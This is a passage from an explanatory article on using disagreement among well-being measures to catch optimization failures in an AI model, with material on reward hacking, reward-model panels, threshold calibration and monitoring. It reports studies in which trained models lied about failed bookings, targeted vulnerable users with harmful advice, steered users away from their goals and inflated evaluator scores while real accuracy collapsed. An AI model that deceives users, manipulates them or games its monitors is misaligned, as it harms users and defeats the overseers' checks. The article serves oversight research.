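| Three self-reports | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Four self-reports | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Two self-reports and a partner's report | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The fourth self-report changes almost nothing. The partner's report makes the average much more reliable and also lets D reflect errors that the self-reports share. Even if the partner's errors had twice the variance, the error of the average would have a variance of 0.62, compared with 0.87 for three self-reports. A less accurate measure from an independent source can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one from the same respondent.

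Partners' reports are harder to collect, and they raise privacy problems, especially when people are asking the assistant about their relationships. They may not be fully independent either, since a partner often learns how someone feels by asking them. Records of sleep, sick days or time spent with friends are possible alternatives that don't depend on anyone's mood when they answer. Each covers only part of well-being, so some of the extra disagreement will come from the measures tracking different things rather than from error.

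## Whether an optimizer can learn to raise every measure at once

The shared errors described so far were accidents, such as water freezing in two sensors or a person in a good mood filling in several questionnaires. An optimizer makes shared errors more likely because it searches for anything that raises the score, and an error that raises every measure does so just as effectively as a real improvement. A disagreement trigger can steer the search toward these errors by blocking those that raise only some of the measures.

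### How joint inflation happens

Suppose a developer has three candidate versions of the assistant. The developer rejects any version with a D above 0.5 and releases the remaining version with the highest average. The last column shows the true change in well-being, which the developer can't see.

| | Returns | Session rating | Questionnaire | Average | D | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
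| Gives better advice | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.007 | +0.5 |
| Sends habit-forming reminders | +3.0 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +1.2 | 1.86 | 0 |
| Lowers expectations | +0.9 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 | 0.007 | 0 |

Without the trigger, the developer would release the version with reminders. The trigger correctly rejects it, and the developer instead releases the version that lowers expectations. That version has the same D as the one that gives better advice, but it leaves users no better off than before.

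The trigger removes versions with large errors that aren't shared across the measures. The remaining versions score well because of real gains or shared error, and D doesn't distinguish between them. The optimizer then picks the version with the highest score, so if shared error is easier to produce than real gains, that version will contain a lot of shared error. If each round of development starts from the version picked in the last round, the error can build up.

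This can happen even if the assistant doesn't intend to deceive anyone, and ordinary A/B testing can have the same result. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the AI safety research group ARC, describes a deliberate version of the problem. Sensor readings are normally consistent because they reflect the same real events, but they are also consistent if someone tampers with the sensors to show a convincing fiction.

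An optimizer could raise every well-being measure in several ways without improving anyone's life. For example, an assistant could lower people's expectations by telling them that most friendships fade and most jobs are dull. People might then give their friendships and jobs higher ratings even though neither had changed. This is probably not what the developer meant by helping, although some people would count the contentment as a real gain.

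An assistant could also change how people use a rating scale. If it often says that a day without disasters is an 8 out of 10, people who used to rate such a day a 6 may start rating it an 8. Scores on the session rating, a daily mood report and the four-week questionnaire would then all rise.

An optimizer can also raise every measure by keeping only the users who are easy to please. Imagine that 60 users score 80 on the questionnaire and 40 users with harder problems score 40, for an average of 64. If a new version gives curt answers to hard problems and 30 of those 40 people leave, the average among the remaining 70 rises to about 74. Ratings and return rates would probably rise too. The developer can prevent this error by following up everyone assigned to a version, including those who leave.

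### How much a search can overstate

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much a search can inflate the average score. Suppose the optimizer generates K candidates and picks the one with the highest average across the measures. The overstatement is the gap between that candidate's average score and its true value. If the errors have a mean of zero and their extremes are no more common than those of a bell curve with variance v, then:

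expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

The logarithm is the natural one. In the earlier example of three measures, v was 0.33 when their errors were independent and 0.87 when the errors had a correlation of 0.8. The limits are then:

| Candidates (K) | Independent errors (v = 0.33) | Correlated errors (v = 0.87) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 4.9 |

The proof bounds the largest error among the K candidates, which the winner's error can't exceed. For any positive number λ, exp(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ × error) over all the candidates, because the largest error supplies one of the terms. Each term averages at most exp(λ²v/2) by the bell-curve assumption. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This bound is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives the formula.

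The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 1,000 candidates to 1,000,000 raises it by about 40%, while going from independent to correlated errors raises it by about 60%. The limit is only an upper bound. In simulations with bell-curve errors, Afrin and Shihab found that the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of it.

In this simple model, filtering out candidates with high disagreement barely helps. If the errors follow a bell curve and all have the same variance and correlation, the error of the average is independent of the differences between the measures. (This is a general property of bell curves, not a result from the paper.) Candidates with a low D therefore have errors just as large, on average, as those with a high D. Rejecting the 500 of 1,000 candidates with the highest D lowers the limit for independent errors only from 2.1 to 2.0, because 500 candidates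 remain. Filtering is more useful when one measure is occasionally far off, for example because of a bug, since a large D then tends to go with a large error.

The formula may not hold for training, where the optimizer uses earlier scores to choose what to try next. Afrin and Shihab prove that it still applies if each new candidate's errors stay within the same limits, whatever the search has already found. An optimizer that has discovered flattery will probably break this condition, because most of its next candidates will be flattering and their errors will no longer average zero.

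### Experiments with panels of reward models

Researchers have tested similar safeguards by optimizing language models against several reward models at once. In an early experiment, Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgment, so they knew the "true" score of every answer (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). They used it to label pairs of answers, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human inconsistency. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, varying only the random seed.

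They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance (the same statistic as D). With a multiplier of 0.5, option B from the earlier example would drop from 0.9 to 0.27, while option A would stay at about 0.9.

When Coste and colleagues picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, true quality declined under the plain average if the labels were noisy, but not under the lowest score or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model to these rules prevented it. With a single reward model, they needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

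*Helping or Herding?* tested panels on human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. The study pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. Panels did improve results. On a summarization task, using a panel of five large models with different pretraining produced summaries that beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with about 85% for a single reward model. Disagreement between the reward models also grew during training, so a trigger would have had a signal to detect.

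But some failures caused no disagreement because every reward model in the panel rewarded them. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data for a helpful assistant were formatted as lists, but after training, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter and reduced the number of figures in them, presumably because omitting a figure avoids the risk of getting it wrong. According to the paper, the optimizer moved far from the data the reward models had learned from, and the reward models all made the same mistakes on the unfamiliar outputs.

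A newer experiment shows every step of joint inflation, including the fall in true performance. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on grade-school math problems without using the correct answers. An evaluator model read each solution and estimated the probability that it was right, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching that of a model trained with the correct answers.

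With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or asserting that it was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then replaced the single evaluator with a panel made up of the model in training and three fixed models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but the panel's average score still rose as accuracy fell. The model had found empty patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed.

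Separate measures can also rise together when they have little to do with the goal. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer. They tested it on 320 questions before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
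| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Gave a yes or no in the required format | 90% | 11% |
| Correct overall | 50% | 7% |

All three rewarded measures rose, but the model mostly stopped answering the question. Its responses grew until they reached the length limit, which cut off the final line where the answer belonged. When it did answer, it was right about 66% of the time, though that is based on only about 35 answers. The measures were crude, and a developer would have noticed the failure at once by counting the responses that contained an answer.

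### Training on simulated users' approval

The experiment closest to the example assistant is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a language model to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users, whose messages and reactions came from other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained it toward the ones the simulated users liked most and away from the ones those users liked least.

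In the four kinds of conversation, users discussed a personal problem as if in therapy, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or asked about politics. The model had ordinary safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of them. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and violence in people who wanted approval for them, leaving out the risks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme political views. Similar changes occurred in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

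In the booking task, the model's booking attempt failed, but users couldn't see the error. They tended to give poor feedback when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy-like conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that task with mostly sensible users and a small minority who could be manipulated into giving good feedback. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave harmful advice mainly to them, while treating everyone else appropriately. The descriptions portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint.

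Harm this concentrated would be hard to detect in averages. If a version lowered the questionnaire scores of 2% of users by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations. An A/B test would need about 39,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that. A test restricted to the affected users would need only about 16 per version, but the developer would have to know who they were.

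Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to review conversations and veto the harmful ones before training. They tested four variants of this: a general instruction to look for harm, a detailed set of principles, a five-point harm score, and training the first model to avoid vetoed responses instead of discarding them. Vetoing often reduced the harm, but no variant was clearly best.

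In the booking task, vetoing stopped the model from lying about successful bookings but led it to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The veto model caught obvious lies but often missed this subtler steering, so user approval and the veto model's approval could both stay high while the user still had no ticket.

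In the therapy and politics tasks, the veto model identified most harmful conversations, yet the trained model still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that passed the review. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. The users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to be easy to manipulate, so the results show that optimization can produce harmful behavior but don't measure how often it does so in real products.

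### Disagreement as a penalty or as an outside check

Coste and colleagues include disagreement in the training score as a penalty, whereas a disagreement trigger monitors it without changing the score. A penalty can prevent some failures, and their results show that it can work. But it also rewards the optimizer for making the measures agree by any means available.

Option B, for example, scores 0.27 with a penalty of half of D. Suppose the assistant gets people to describe their lives more cheerfully, raising the questionnaire effect from −0.3 to +0.6 without any real improvement. The plain average would rise by 0.3, but the penalized score would rise by 0.57, to 0.84, because the disagreement would also shrink. The penalty would therefore almost double the reward for corrupting the one measure that had indicated a problem.

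*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a general argument for keeping such checks outside training. In its example, a developer's training ideas produce a good model 10% of the time, and 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones pass a test. Bad models need only a tiny change to pass. If the developer trains the model to pass the test, the chance that a passing model is good probably stays near 10%. That last estimate is a judgment about how training tends to go.

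If the developer instead tests only finished models, discards any that fail and starts again with another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 good ones pass, but so do 9 of the 90 bad ones.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that neither training on a test nor saving it for evaluation is always better. Training on a test makes it less informative but may also produce more good models. If it raised the share of good models from 10% to 60%, the developer would have a better than 50% chance of getting a good model even if the test became useless. Whether a penalty for disagreement among well-being measures has this benefit depends on whether it is easier to make the measures agree by helping people or by inflating every measure. A developer who uses the penalty should no longer treat low disagreement as reassuring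 and needs another measure for the final check.

### Restarting until the alarm is silent

Keeping the trigger outside training doesn't fully protect it. Suppose that each time it fires, the developer stops training, repairs the assistant and starts again, until a version passes. Each firing influences the next version, so the developer and the training process together are optimizing against the trigger. If none of 20 repairs fixes the problem, but each repaired version has an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 88%.

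The calculation that gave 50% assumed fresh, independent attempts. Repairs to the same assistant are not independent. According to the reply, even new training runs usually share most of their ideas, and each failure is evidence that those ideas are bad. The alarm's silence is therefore more reassuring on the first attempt than on the twentieth.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how quickly a held-out dataset can become unreliable as a test. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They then kept the features that correlated with the label in both datasets and combined the best 500 into a predictor. The predictor scored over 63% on the held-out data because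 they had already used that data to choose the features. They list checking a stopping condition as one of the ways people reuse held-out data.

Their remedy is to limit what each check reveals. In one method, if the training and held-out results are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst gets the held-out result with noise added, and the method allows only a fixed number of these noisy results. In the experiment, the method prevented the false result and still found real patterns when the researchers added some.

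Dwork and colleagues also prove that after k yes-or-no checks, the next check is at most 2ᵏ times as likely to mislead as it would be with fresh data. If a trigger reports only "alarm" or "no alarm", ten checks can raise a one-in-a-million chance of error to at most about one in a thousand. A dashboard that shows every measure to several decimal places reveals far more information.

Engineers need details of a failure to repair the assistant, so the developer could study the failure in one group of users and confirm the repair in another. This protects only against patterns that appear in one group by chance. If the repaired assistant flatters everyone, a new group will give inflated scores too. Changing the measures after each failure is not a complete solution either. In their survey of the field, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that models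 and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots.

### Defences and their evidence

Random audits have the most direct experimental support. Rentschler and Roberts showed their evaluator the correct answer to 10% of the math problems, and accuracy stayed stable through long training. With 1%, it declined slightly. A small share may have been enough because the reward was the logarithm of the probability of being correct, so a 99% probability gives a reward of about −0.01 and a 0.1% probability gives about −6.9. The model also couldn't distinguish the problems that the evaluator would check against the correct answer from the rest.

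An audit of the assistant would be much less certain, since no answer key exists for well-being. The auditor might interview a user in depth or read a conversation carefully. The developer should choose cases at random, not by disagreement, so that the audit can also catch joint inflation. If the assistant harms 2% of users, a random sample of 150 users has a 95% chance of including at least one who was harmed, although the auditor still has to recognize the harm.

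The evidence for held-out measures is also fairly good, but their usefulness depends on which measure the developer holds out. *Helping or Herding?* judged its trained models with two evaluators that had played no part in training, only one of which had learned from the same preference data as the reward models. The other revealed more failures, which suggests that the first shared some of the reward models' errors. Williams and colleagues also used held-out tests, but these were general and missed harm that occurred only with particular users. A held-out measure should therefore cover the people and topics the assistant deals with.

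Measures that work by different mechanisms should be harder to inflate together. In a small example of what happens without such measures, Sahoo and Shenk checked whether the case names in their trained model's answers had a plausible format, and every one passed. The model had learned to produce surface features like format, so detecting invented cases would require looking them up in a legal database. The equivalent check for well-being might use sleep records or reports from a partner, but none of these experiments tested such a combination of measures under optimization.

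The evidence for using delayed outcomes as a check is weaker. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, health questionnaires showed no benefit from the versions that people had found more engaging, but nobody was optimizing the questionnaire scores. In the booking task, a rating collected on the day of travel would expose a lie about a booking, because the user would have no ticket, but it would probably not expose an assistant that had talked the user out of the trip. A delayed measure also stops being an independent check once the developer uses it to choose the next version.

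Limiting optimization has worked in some experiments. The small drift penalty used by Coste and colleagues prevented a decline that their panel alone could not, and early stopping avoided the collapse in the math experiment. Under the search formula, cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10 reduces the possible overstatement by only about 40%, which suggests that limiting candidates has a modest effect.

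However, caution in one stage of training may not carry over to the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a model at three settings that differed in how close it had to stay to its original behavior, then optimized it against three reward models. Their measure of proxy failure was 31 for the least cautious setting, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most cautious. This is weak evidence, since three settings would fall in that order by chance one time in six. But it is a reason to measure how a limit affects true performance instead of assuming that a stricter limit is safer.

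## How to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more proxy failures, so fewer people end up with a version that doesn't help them. It also stops more sound updates, which takes reviewers' time and delays improvements. Lowering the threshold helps catch only failures that make the measures diverge, because errors shared by all the measures don't change D.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

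Responding to an alarm makes sense when:

chance of failure × loss averted > cost of responding

If a review takes 10 hours of staff time and averts a loss equivalent to 100 hours whenever an update is bad, it is worth doing when the chance of a bad update exceeds 10%. If reviewers recognize only half of the bad updates, a review averts an average of 50 hours of loss per bad update, and the break-even point rises to 20%.

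This is a version of a classical result about classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits C. K. Chow with working out in 1957 when a classifier should decline to answer. In the usual setup, described in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a correct answer has a penalty of 0, a wrong one has a penalty of 1, and declining has a penalty c somewhere in between. With two categories, Chow's rule is to answer only when the more likely category has a probability above 1 − c. If c is above 0.5, declining is never worthwhile, because even a coin flip is wrong only half the time.

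In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the classifier answers only when it is more than 80% sure. A developer applying this rule to updates would release those with less than a 20% chance of failure, block those with more than an 80% chance, and send the rest to a person. These limits assume that blocking a sound update is as bad as releasing a faulty one. If releasing a faulty one is worse, the lower limit falls below 20%. The developer only needs to know which side of each limit the probability is on, not its exact value.

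It is often hard to weigh harm against review time. Few developers could say how many hours of review would be worth spending to spare a thousand people a slightly lonelier month. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative, in which the developer sets a maximum error rate for the cases the classifier answers and then has it answer as many as possible within that limit. A developer can also cap the number of reviews, which suits a team with limited staff. But a team that reviews the five updates with the highest D each month will review five whether none of that month's updates are bad or twenty are.

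Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend a method that instead uses the rates of correct and false detections at each possible threshold, together with the costs.

### Base rates

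Suppose that 2% of updates fail, and that the trigger catches 80% of failures and fires on 5% of sound updates. Out of 1,000 updates, 20 fail and the trigger catches 16 of them. It also fires on 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, or about one in four, so review is worthwhile if the loss averted by catching one failure outweighs the burden of about four reviews. When the trigger doesn't fire, the chance of failure drops from 2% to about 0.4%.

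These results depend heavily on how common failure is. The same trigger would be right 64% of the time it fired if 10% of updates failed, but only 3% of the time if 0.2% failed.

The next table adds a higher and a lower threshold to the same example.

| Threshold | Failures caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Medium | 16 | 49 | 25% |
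| Low | 19 | 147 | 11% |

A threshold can be too low even if the average alarm is worth reviewing. Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds 45 alarms, of which 6 are real. Reviewing the added alarms is worthwhile only if catching a bad update averts a loss at least 7.5 times the cost of a review, although the break-even ratio across all alarms at the medium threshold is only about four. Lowering the threshold from medium to low adds 101 alarms and catches 3 more failures, so the ratio has to be at least about 34. If a bad update costs as much as 20 reviews, the medium threshold is the best of the three.

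A developer has to estimate these rates from past updates, which include few failures. If a threshold caught 16 of 20 failures, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because a failure that every measure missed may never have been recorded as one.

### Repeated checks

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single check. If the developer checks a sound version every week for 20 weeks, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Checking 20 groups of users in the same week has the same effect. If each check reuses earlier data, the results are correlated and the chance is below 64%, but can still be far above 5%.

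The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. With 20 checks, each gets a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed 5%. But the developer has to decide on the number of checks in advance, and the stricter standard makes each check more likely to miss a failure.

Sequential tests let the developer check as often as they like. One kind, based on work by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, keeps a running score of the evidence. Suppose returns and questionnaire scores move in opposite directions in 10% of weeks for a sound version and 40% of weeks for a failing one. The score starts at 1. Each week with a conflict multiplies it by 4 (40% divided by 10%), and each week without one multiplies it by two-thirds (60% divided by 90%). The trigger fires if the score reaches 20, which takes at least three conflicts.

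For sound versions, the score averages 1 after any number of weeks, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × ⅔ = 1, and it can't be negative. If the developer froze each score when it reached 20, and more than 5% of sound versions ever got there, those versions alone would raise the average above 1. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the checking continues.

The sequential test is slower, taking roughly 12 weeks to catch a failing version. A trigger that fired at the first conflict would take 2.5 weeks on average, but it would also stop 88% of sound versions within 20 weeks. The sequential test's 5% limit also depends on knowing how often sound versions show a conflict. If they show one in 15% of weeks instead of the assumed 10%, their average score grows by about 17% a week, and the limit no longer holds.

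### A fixed threshold on the Boeing 737 MAX

Another way to reduce false alarms is to ignore a gap unless it lasts. Boeing did this on the 737 MAX after two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down in both crashes because it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor that gave false readings.

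The updated software compares the plane's two sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time while the flaps are up, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing's *737 max software updates* gives the same figure. Boeing based this threshold on the sensors' tolerances and on the brief differences that airflow normally causes between the two sides of the plane. A separate cockpit message that the sensors disagree has a higher threshold, and appears only if the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

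A fixed threshold is reasonable here because both sensors measure the same angle, engineers know how far two working sensors can differ, and nothing on the plane is optimizing for agreement between them. But this comparison would miss a shared error like the one near Perpignan, where the two frozen sensors differed by only 0.4 degrees.

### Calibration against human judgments

Well-being measures have no known tolerances, so the developer has to calibrate a threshold on cases where a better judgment is available. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to do this with a guarantee. In its system, an AI judge predicts which of two answers people would prefer. A small, cheap model judges first and passes the case to a stronger one if its confidence is below a threshold. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict, and a developer could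 send the case to a person.

Jung and colleagues compute the confidence score by prompting the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the resulting probabilities. Confidence is low when the five simulated people disagree. On one standard set of chatbot answers, this reduced GPT-4's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.217 to 0.095. Giving the simulated people random preferences still reduced the error to 0.113, so most of the improvement didn't depend on imitating real people.

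To choose the threshold, Jung and colleagues compare the judge's verdicts with the majority view of human raters on 500 cases. They start with the strictest threshold and loosen it in small steps. At each step, they calculate an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people. They stop when this limit exceeds the target and keep the last threshold that passed. Suppose the target is 10% and the judge accepts 200 cases. If it disagrees on 12 of them (6%), the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If it disagrees on 16 (8%), the limit is about 11%, so the threshold fails. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure avoids trying many thresholds until one passes by luck.

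With the target agreement rate and the confidence level both set to 90%, the method guarantees at least a 90% chance that calibration produces a threshold at which the judge agrees with people on at least 90% of the cases it accepts. Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, dividing the data at random 1,000 times. The judge reached 90% agreement in 90.8% of the runs and accepted 55.7% of cases on average. They also tried a simpler method, using GPT-4 alone and the loosest threshold with a raw disagreement rate under 10%. It accepted 57.7% of cases but reached the target in only 47.5% of the runs. The allowance for an unlucky sample therefore made the judge much more likely to reach the target, while only slightly reducing the share of cases it accepted.

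With a target of 80% agreement on real chatbot conversations, the system accepted 79.1% of cases, and the two cheaper models handled 88.1% of those. When GPT-4 judged every case, it almost never reached that target.

However, this guarantee is about agreement with human preferences, and people often prefer sycophantic answers. A judge could meet a 90% agreement target and still favor the version that leaves people worse off. In-depth interviews would be a better standard for the assistant than preferences, though 500 of them would be expensive.

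### Thresholds that adjust to outcomes

A developer can also keep adjusting the threshold as results come in. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, propose a method for any system with a single setting that makes it more or less cautious. After each decision, the developer observes a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1, and applies this update:

new caution = old caution + step × (loss − target)

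With a target of 5% and a step of 0.1, a failure (a loss of 1) raises caution by 0.095, and a sound decision (no loss) lowers it by 0.005. One failure cancels out 19 sound decisions, so caution stays level when one decision in 20 fails. More caution means a lower threshold for a disagreement trigger, so the developer would lower the threshold for D by 0.095 after each failure and raise it by 0.005 after each sound decision.

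The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. Over T decisions, caution changes by step × (total loss − T × target). Rearranging gives:

average loss = target + (final caution − initial caution) / (step × T)

If caution can't rise indefinitely, the last term shrinks toward zero or below as T grows, and the average loss ends up at or below the target. Caution stops rising if some setting is safe, meaning that losses there stay at or below the target. For the trigger, this setting is a threshold of zero, at which every update sets off the response. That threshold is safe only if the response is harmless, which depends on the fallback policy.

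If the threshold starts at 0.5 and the response never causes a loss, the average loss after T updates is at most 5% + 6/T, which is 11% after 100 updates and 5.6% after 1,000. The proof makes no assumption about which updates arrive, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them.

The limit on harm also holds if disagreement is a poor warning sign, but the trigger is then useless. If most failures come from errors that the measures share, they will continue until the threshold is so low that the trigger stops nearly every update. The method limits harm but doesn't ensure that the assistant improves.

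The step size matters in practice. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The robot avoided collisions when the step was large enough, but with a step near zero it adapted too slowly and hit people.

The developer must also be able to observe the losses. If the assistant has learned to inflate scores on the questionnaire that measures them, the recorded losses will be close to zero and the threshold will keep rising even though people are no better off. Delay is a less serious problem, since Overman and Bayati (2026) prove in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that if each loss arrives at most d decisions late, the limit after T decisions rises by d/T. For an assistant with nightly updates and a questionnaire after 28 days, the limit becomes 39% after 100 updates and 8.4% after 1,000. They also show that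 random errors in the observed losses average out over time, but a consistent error does not.

### A test in text adventure games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each action would be. Five overseers, all running on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. For each action, the system added up how far the overseers' scores were from their scores for a safe baseline action. It multiplied this total by the current level of caution, subtracted the result from the usefulness rating, and chose the action with the highest final score.

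This penalty adds up how far each overseer's score is from the baseline, so it can be large even when the overseers agree completely. If all five score an action three points below the baseline, the penalty is 15. The system can therefore respond to a concern that all the overseers share, which D would miss. However, the penalty is also 15 when all five score an action three points above the baseline.

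The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps. Violations are unethical acts the system could have avoided by choosing another action.

| | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
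| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

Violation rates were close to the targets in both games. They slightly exceeded the 5% target, probably because 100 steps is too short for the initial excess to fade. The effect of caution on reward varied more between the games. A 15% target did not reduce reward in the first game but reduced it by about a fifth in the second.

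In the games, Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, so a loss was available after every step. The developer of a well-being assistant would have to wait for evidence of harm. The baseline in the games was safe by definition because it was the action with the fewest counted violations, but a developer couldn't be sure that any fallback was harmless.

### Why calibration can fail after optimization

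Calibrating on past cases works only if future cases resemble them, and optimization changes the cases. Suppose the developer in the base-rate example calibrated the trigger on early versions of the assistant and then optimized heavily. Failures are now five times as common, and the trigger catches only 20% of them because most come from errors the measures share.

| Per 1,000 updates | Before | After |
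|---|---|---|
| Failing updates | 20 | 100 |
| Failures caught | 16 | 20 |
| Failures missed | 4 | 80 |
| False alarms | 49 | 45 |
| Total alarms | 65 | 65 |

The number of alarms hasn't changed, so a developer who monitored only the alarm rate wouldn't notice the problem. Reviewing the alarms would be even more misleading, because the share of real alarms has risen from 25% to 31%. The problem is visible only among the updates that set off no alarm. A random sample of 100 of those would have contained about 0.4 failures on average before optimization and about 9 afterward.

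The guarantee from Jung and colleagues doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the 500 calibration cases. The search formula from Afrin and Shihab has a similar weakness. A developer should therefore recalibrate on randomly chosen output from the current version.

A fixed setting can fail even when conditions change for reasons unrelated to the optimizer. Overman and Bayati simulated an agent crossing a grid while trying not to harm animals, which are common in summer and rare in winter. In a short winter test, an agent with a fixed level of caution stayed in one place for up to 33 steps and visited 19 cells, while one with adjustable caution visited 36. In summer, the fixed agent waited longer and still did more harm. Over longer runs with nearly equal violation rates, the adjustable agent earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the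 fixed agent. Adjustment worked because the agent could observe every harm.

### Individuals, groups and irreversible actions

The same value of D can be ordinary for one person and alarming for a large group. In the earlier example, three measures fluctuate independently by one standard deviation from week to week. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve and nothing has changed, the chance that one person's D exceeds x is e^(−1.5x), so a threshold of 2.0 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. When D is calculated from the averages of 1,000 people, a threshold of 0.002 gives the same rate. A single threshold of 0.5 would flag 47% of individuals every week but would miss gaps between group averages that are far too large to be chance.

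The best threshold for a group will often be higher than 0.002, because a gap can be real but too small to matter. The cost rule can be used to decide how much higher. For individuals, even a 5% rate would produce 5,000 false alarms a week among 100,000 users. In the companion trial, an individual alarm was also little help in judging whether the AI was responsible. The response to such an alarm should therefore take little effort, such as asking the person how things are going.

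Different groups of users may also need different thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* proposes a separate threshold for each category when the probabilities contain errors, and reports a better trade-off than with Chow's single rule. New users may have noisier ratings than long-standing ones, and the same gap may be more worrying among people who discuss bereavement than among people who plan meals. But each additional group adds another check, so the developer also has to correct for the number of groups.

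Irreversible actions need much lower thresholds because the loss averted by review is so large. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) extends Chow's rule to let the penalty for declining vary from case to case, and the developer can vary the loss averted in the same way. For example, if averting a serious mistake in advice to resign from a job or cut off a relative is worth 1,000 times the burden of a review, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 0.1%. With the rates from the base-rate example, that chance is still about 0.4% when the trigger does not fire, so a person should review every such case, whatever the value of D. Adjusting the threshold after each observed loss is a poor substitute because it allows some losses by design. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

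## Deferring to human reviewers

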